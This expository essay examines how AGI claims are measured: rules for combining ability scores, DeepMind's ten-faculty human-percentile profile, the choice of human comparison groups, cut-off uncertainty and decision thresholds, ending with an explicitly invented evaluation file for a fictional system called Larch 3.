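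coherence score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ *M*ₚ d*p*

He applied this to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, with a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%.

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 therefore scores above 50% under one rule and below 25% under the other, although the underlying profile is almost unchanged.

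The 24% also depends on how Fourati handles zeros and which exponents he averages over. A single zero makes the true geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny number. The published 16% matches a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, that figure would be about 39%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a score of 1% from one of a millionth, so the data don't show which floor is right. Averaging over exponents from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 46%, because nearly all the negative exponents contribute zeros.

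Fourati argues that his score is more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. This is weak support because two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing. A benchmark's designers can lower every system's percentage by adding harder puzzles.

Fourati's better argument is that abilities depend on one another. A system that can't retain what it learned yesterday will do badly at a month-long project however well it reasons, and extra points in mathematics won't help. This supports strict rules for claims about work that needs all the abilities together. In a simulation, Fourati raised GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30%. That adds only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. If a little memory makes so many more jobs possible,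 the geometric mean tracks usefulness better than the arithmetic mean does.

But strict rules can also give far too much weight to a minor skill. When Fourati applied a geometric mean within each ability as well, GPT-5's auditory score fell from about 60% to nearly zero, because the model got no points for rhythm, musical judgement or hearing the separate sounds in words. Many intelligent adults can't keep a beat, and people who are deaf or blind can have the same general intelligence as any other adult, so a rule that sets the whole score to zero for one missing sense doesn't fit how we judge people.

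Psychology is a poor guide to which rule to use. Fourati cites the interdependence of human abilities as a reason for a strict rule, but ordinary IQ tests add up the scores on their parts, which lets strengths offset weaknesses. This works fairly well for people because those who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, and hardly anyone scores near the maximum on nine parts and zero on the tenth. AI systems do have such profiles, so the choice of rule matters far more for them.

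The minimum also has a statistical problem. Suppose that a system's true ability is 80% in all ten areas and each measured score has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 74% on average, so the minimum underrates the system because it picks out the score with the largest downward error. The minimum also makes the level depend on a single test. When the inputs are separate benchmarks, as in Fourati's second example with 17 of them, a very hard benchmark can lower the result even if the system is as good as any person at the ability that benchmark tests.

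Universities often avoid both extremes when they set English requirements, by requiring a certain overall score and a lower minimum in each part of the test. A level for AI systems could work the same way. Someone would have to justify each minimum, but readers could see which weaknesses rule out the level and which only lower the overall score.

### DeepMind's profile without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, proposes comparing a system with people on ten faculties, without an overall score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones.

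The evaluation has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out from training, vary in difficulty and format, and isolate particular abilities. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which means a high-school degree in the United States.
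3. For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. These ten percentages form its profile.

The paper describes three possible profiles. A system below the median on at least one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would still want further checks before drawing conclusions.

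A system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties has met a standard that most people in the sample would fail. If human scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all of them. If the faculties were independent, it would be about 1 in 1,000.

Evaluators using this approach also have to specify what counts as the system. DeepMind's researchers want to test the whole product, with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. The researchers propose giving the human participants the same tools, which keeps the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

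Most of this is still a proposal. The profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems, and the researchers say that existing benchmarks aren't good enough to produce real ones. Many benchmarks are public and therefore open to contamination, and few cover learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition. When Google announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and Google planned to announce the results on 1 June. Even a good new test would need results from a representative human sample before it could contribute to a profile.

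The link between faculties and real work also needs evidence. The researchers expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, but they call for studies to test such connections. Hendrycks and colleagues went further by grading two models, but they don't claim that their total predicts a system's economic value. Fourati calculates the coherence score from existing scores and doesn't test whether it predicts success at work better than an ordinary mean.

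### Human abilities as a template for machines

Both lists of ten abilities come from research on people, so they can leave out abilities that people share and machines lack. Psychologists found the abilities using factor analysis, which detects abilities in which people differ. Nearly all adults know that a ball still exists when a cup covers it, so a test of this would produce almost no differences and no factor. Yet GPT-4o often failed questions of this kind in the study by Li and colleagues. DeepMind's list is less exposed to this problem because it also draws on brain imaging, experiments and studies of patients.

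The divisions between human abilities may not suit AI systems. Psychologists separate working memory from long-term memory because the two can fail separately in people. An AI system might draw on the text it is reading, saved notes and knowledge from training, and a tester has to decide which kind of human memory each corresponds to. DeepMind's researchers avoid some of this problem by asking how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. They also accept that some human faculties may be irrelevant to AI systems and that these systems may have abilities with no human counterpart. For instance, a language model takes in text directly, without having to see, hear or touch it as a person does.

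*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits Hendrycks and colleagues with basing their definition on a theory that they can't revise to suit a result. But they still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines, the memory conditions and the rule for combining scores. Their definition also doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. These choices can change the result, so an established theory makes the list of abilities more stable than the score.

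Psychologists disagree about the theory as well. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argued in 2019 that the evidence for many of its separate broad abilities is weak after accounting for the general factor. If they are right, ten equally weighted abilities may be more than human data can support.

Despite these objections, human abilities can still serve as the reference for a claim that a system matches people. Saying that a system equals a well-educated adult means comparing it with what such adults can do, even if the system does it differently. The objections are stronger when a tester uses the same categories to explain why a system fails, or assumes that two abilities will occur together in a machine because they do in people.

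### Which people to compare with

A percentile can change a great deal when the comparison group changes. Suppose that an AI system scores 72 on a test of financial reasoning, and that scores in three human groups follow normal distributions with these invented figures:

| Comparison group | Mean score | Standard deviation | Percentile of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 | 15 | 93rd |
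| Adults with upper secondary education | 55 | 14 | 89th |
| Skilled finance workers | 70 | 10 | 58th |

The system passes a 90th-percentile cut-off for "expert" in the first group, just misses it in the second and falls far below it in the third. All three percentiles are correct, but only the third applies to the Expert level in "Levels of AGI", because "Levels of AGI" defines its percentiles relative to adults with the relevant skill.

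Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to replace such shifting comparisons with one reference group, the population of the whole world. Most existing human baselines come from people who are easy to recruit, such as students and online workers, and these people are often richer and better educated than the world average. On their scale, the difficulty of a question depends on the share of the world's people, *P*, who would get it right:

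level = −log_*B*(*P*)

With a base *B* of 10, a question that 1 in 10 people can answer has level 1, and one that 1 in 100 can answer has level 2. The researchers estimated a separate base for each ability so that a given level would be equally rare across abilities.

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers started with results from school assessments such as PISA and from other cognitive tests. They gave a language model each question, a description of the people who had answered it and their success rate, and asked it to estimate the rate for the world's population, allowing for age, schooling, health and language. To check the method, they had the model predict a full sample's results from those of subgroups, and they reported low errors for the best versions. This check shows that the method can work within populations that took the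 tests, but not how accurate the estimates are for people who haven't taken any such test.

A world average helps describe how rare an ability is, but it is a low bar for many jobs. If 40% of students in one country can solve a problem and the researchers estimate 10% for the world, solving it looks much more impressive on the world scale. An employer deciding whether to use a system for legal work needs to know how it compares with lawyers.

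METR made the opposite choice for its time horizons. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its human testers were skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years of relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. No human attempted 21 of the 169 tasks, so researchers estimated how long those would take. A three-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take such specialists three hours, and an ordinary office worker might never finish them.

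*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, covers the facts a reader needs about a human baseline. A report should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, how long they had and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no baseline, the report should explain why. This information would be just as useful in a report on general abilities.

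### Setting a cut-off

Levels defined by percentiles take their cut-offs from a human sample. Educational testers often need a cut-off that reflects a standard of competence instead, because the median candidate for a medical licence might not be safe to treat patients. In the Angoff method, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. If they estimate 90% for 40 questions and 70% for the other 60, the cut-off is 0.9 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 78 out of 100.

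Another method is to give the test to people whom supervisors have judged competent or not, and find the score that best separates the two groups. Both methods rely on human judgement, but they make it explicit, and a second panel can show how much it varies. For AI systems, the panel also has to avoid assuming that a system that passes has the other abilities a human candidate would have.

A cut-off has its own margin of error. Suppose a system scores 81, with a standard error of 2 points, and the 90th percentile of skilled adults is 78. If this percentile comes from a random sample of 100 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, its standard error is about 1.7 points. The system's lead of 3 points then has a standard error of √(2² + 1.7²), or 2.6. Without other information, the probability that the system is really above the cut-off is about 87%. A report that calls the system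 an expert without mentioning this uncertainty overstates how certain the conclusion is.

Uncertainty about each result matters more when a level requires a pass on every ability. If a tester is 95% confident of each of ten passes and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). To be 95% confident of the whole set, the tester needs about 99.5% confidence in each. Reports can address this by allowing three results for each ability: above the cut-off, below it, or too close to call. The third includes cases that more testing could settle, which a forced yes or no would hide.

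These margins cover only random error. A narrower interval around the score doesn't help if the tasks don't measure the ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* therefore lists doubts about task quality and construct validity as sources of uncertainty, along with the variation between a system's repeated answers. Those doubts are much harder to quantify, so a report should describe them in words.

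### When the cost of a mistake differs

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the consequences of a wrong conclusion. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, reaching the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it tightened security around the model. The company classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

A simple decision rule shows when it makes sense to act before knowing for certain. If *M* is the cost of missing a dangerous ability and *F* is the cost of a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile when the probability of the ability is greater than:

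*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

The potential harms are different when announcing that a system has reached AGI. A false announcement could lead employers to rely on the system for work it can't do, while delaying a true one by a few months may do little harm. If a false announcement is nine times as harmful as the delay, the same reasoning supports an announcement only when the probability is at least 90%. Someone who gives a 30% probability to each of the dangerous ability and the general level should therefore lock down the model but not announce AGI.

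If a model has taken no cybersecurity tests, its developer cannot rule out that it has a dangerous cybersecurity ability, and may have good reason to restrict it until it has been tested. But a lack of tests can never support a claim that the model has reached a given level. That claim needs positive results that a system below the level would be unlikely to get.

People will disagree about how harmful mistakes are, and developers don't bear all of the harm. A company may gain customers and investment from an announcement while its users suffer from the mistakes. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the required probability before the results are known.

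### An illustrative file for an invented system

Before combining results from different studies, a tester has to check that they belong to the same argument. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two sound studies don't automatically support a conclusion together. A benchmark might test a bare model on legal questions, while a law firm tests a product built on that model, with a search tool and lawyers who correct its drafts. Both studies concern "legal work", but the model's benchmark result doesn't explain the product's success. Makers of legal research tools had advertised that the tools' design prevented hallucinations, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

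Reynolds suggests checking that adjacent studies match in the system they tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. He also quotes the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who wrote that strong evidence for one part of an argument doesn't make up for weaknesses in others. So even someone who lets a system's strengths offset its weaknesses can't fill a gap in the evidence about learning by adding more reasoning tasks.

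The following file is an illustration, with an invented system, Larch 3, and invented results. An outside organisation gave Larch 3 2,000 held-out tasks, 200 for each of DeepMind's ten faculties, on machines that the developer couldn't monitor. The system had one attempt at each task and no internet access. A representative sample of 600 adults with at least an upper secondary education did the same tasks, divided among them, under the same conditions. The 95% intervals are wide enough to hold for all ten faculties at once.

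| Faculty | Percentile in the adult sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 93 | 88 to 96 |
| Reasoning | 88 | 82 to 93 |
| Problem solving | 84 | 77 to 90 |
| Memory | 71 | 63 to 79 |
| Perception | 66 | 57 to 74 |
| Social cognition | 64 | 55 to 72 |
| Attention | 62 | 53 to 70 |
| Metacognition | 58 | 49 to 66 |
| Executive functions | 55 | 46 to 64 |
| Learning | 31 | 23 to 40 |

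The file also contains these results for the same version of the system:

- **New kinds of task.** The testers forecast a 70% success rate on each of three kinds of task that they hadn't used before. Larch 3 scored 72% on one, 68% on another and 41% on the third, scheduling deliveries.
- **Irrelevant changes.** When the testers reworded questions, Larch 3's score fell by 2 points and people's by 3.
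- **Relevant changes.** When they made a question impossible to answer, Larch 3 answered it anyway 35% of the time, compared with 12% for people.
- **Repetition.** On 100 office tasks with eight attempts at each, it succeeded 78% of the time. It completed 49 of the tasks on all eight attempts.
- **Independent repeat.** A second laboratory wrote its own reasoning and problem-solving tasks, tested Larch 3 and a new adult sample on them, and found percentiles within 3 points of the originals.
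- **Skilled workers.** The developer compared Larch 3 with 40 accountants on 60 accounting tasks and placed it at the 54th percentile, with an interval from 38 to 70. No outside tester has repeated this.

Reynolds classes each claim as supported, defeated by specific evidence, or unresolved because the evidence is missing or too imprecise. The file gives these results:

| Statement about Larch 3 | Status | Reason |
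|---|---|---|
| It reasons better than the median adult in the sample | Supported | The whole interval is above 50, and a second laboratory found much the same |
| It is above the sample's median on most of the ten faculties | Supported | Seven intervals are entirely above 50 |
| It is above the sample's median on all ten | Defeated | The interval for learning is entirely below 50 |
| It is at least as good as the median accountant at accounting tasks | Unresolved | The interval includes 50, and only the developer has run the test |
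| It succeeds at least 90% of the time on office tasks like these | Defeated | Its success rate was 78%, with an upper limit of about 86% |
| It is an AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it | Unresolved | Nobody has graded it on their tasks, though the result for learning counts against it |

Whether Larch 3 gets a general label would depend on the rule for combining the faculties. Its average percentile is 67, so a scheme that averages the faculties and sets the cut-off at 50 would rate it at or above the level of an adult in the sample, but a scheme that requires every faculty to reach 50 would not. A developer could honestly use the first scheme by naming the rule and printing the result for learning next to the label.

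Neither scheme would make Larch 3 "Competent" as Morris and colleagues use the word. That level requires performance at or above the median of skilled adults, and the file has a comparison with skilled workers in only one occupation. The general sample can't replace the missing comparisons, however large it is.

The results on unanswerable questions and delivery scheduling also limit what a customer can infer from the supported statements. A firm that wants to plan routes with Larch 3 should test it on its own routes, including some that no driver could complete. The file describes only Larch 3, so if the developer releases Larch 4, testers could start by repeating a random sample of tasks from each faculty on it, then run the full set again for any faculty whose results have changed.
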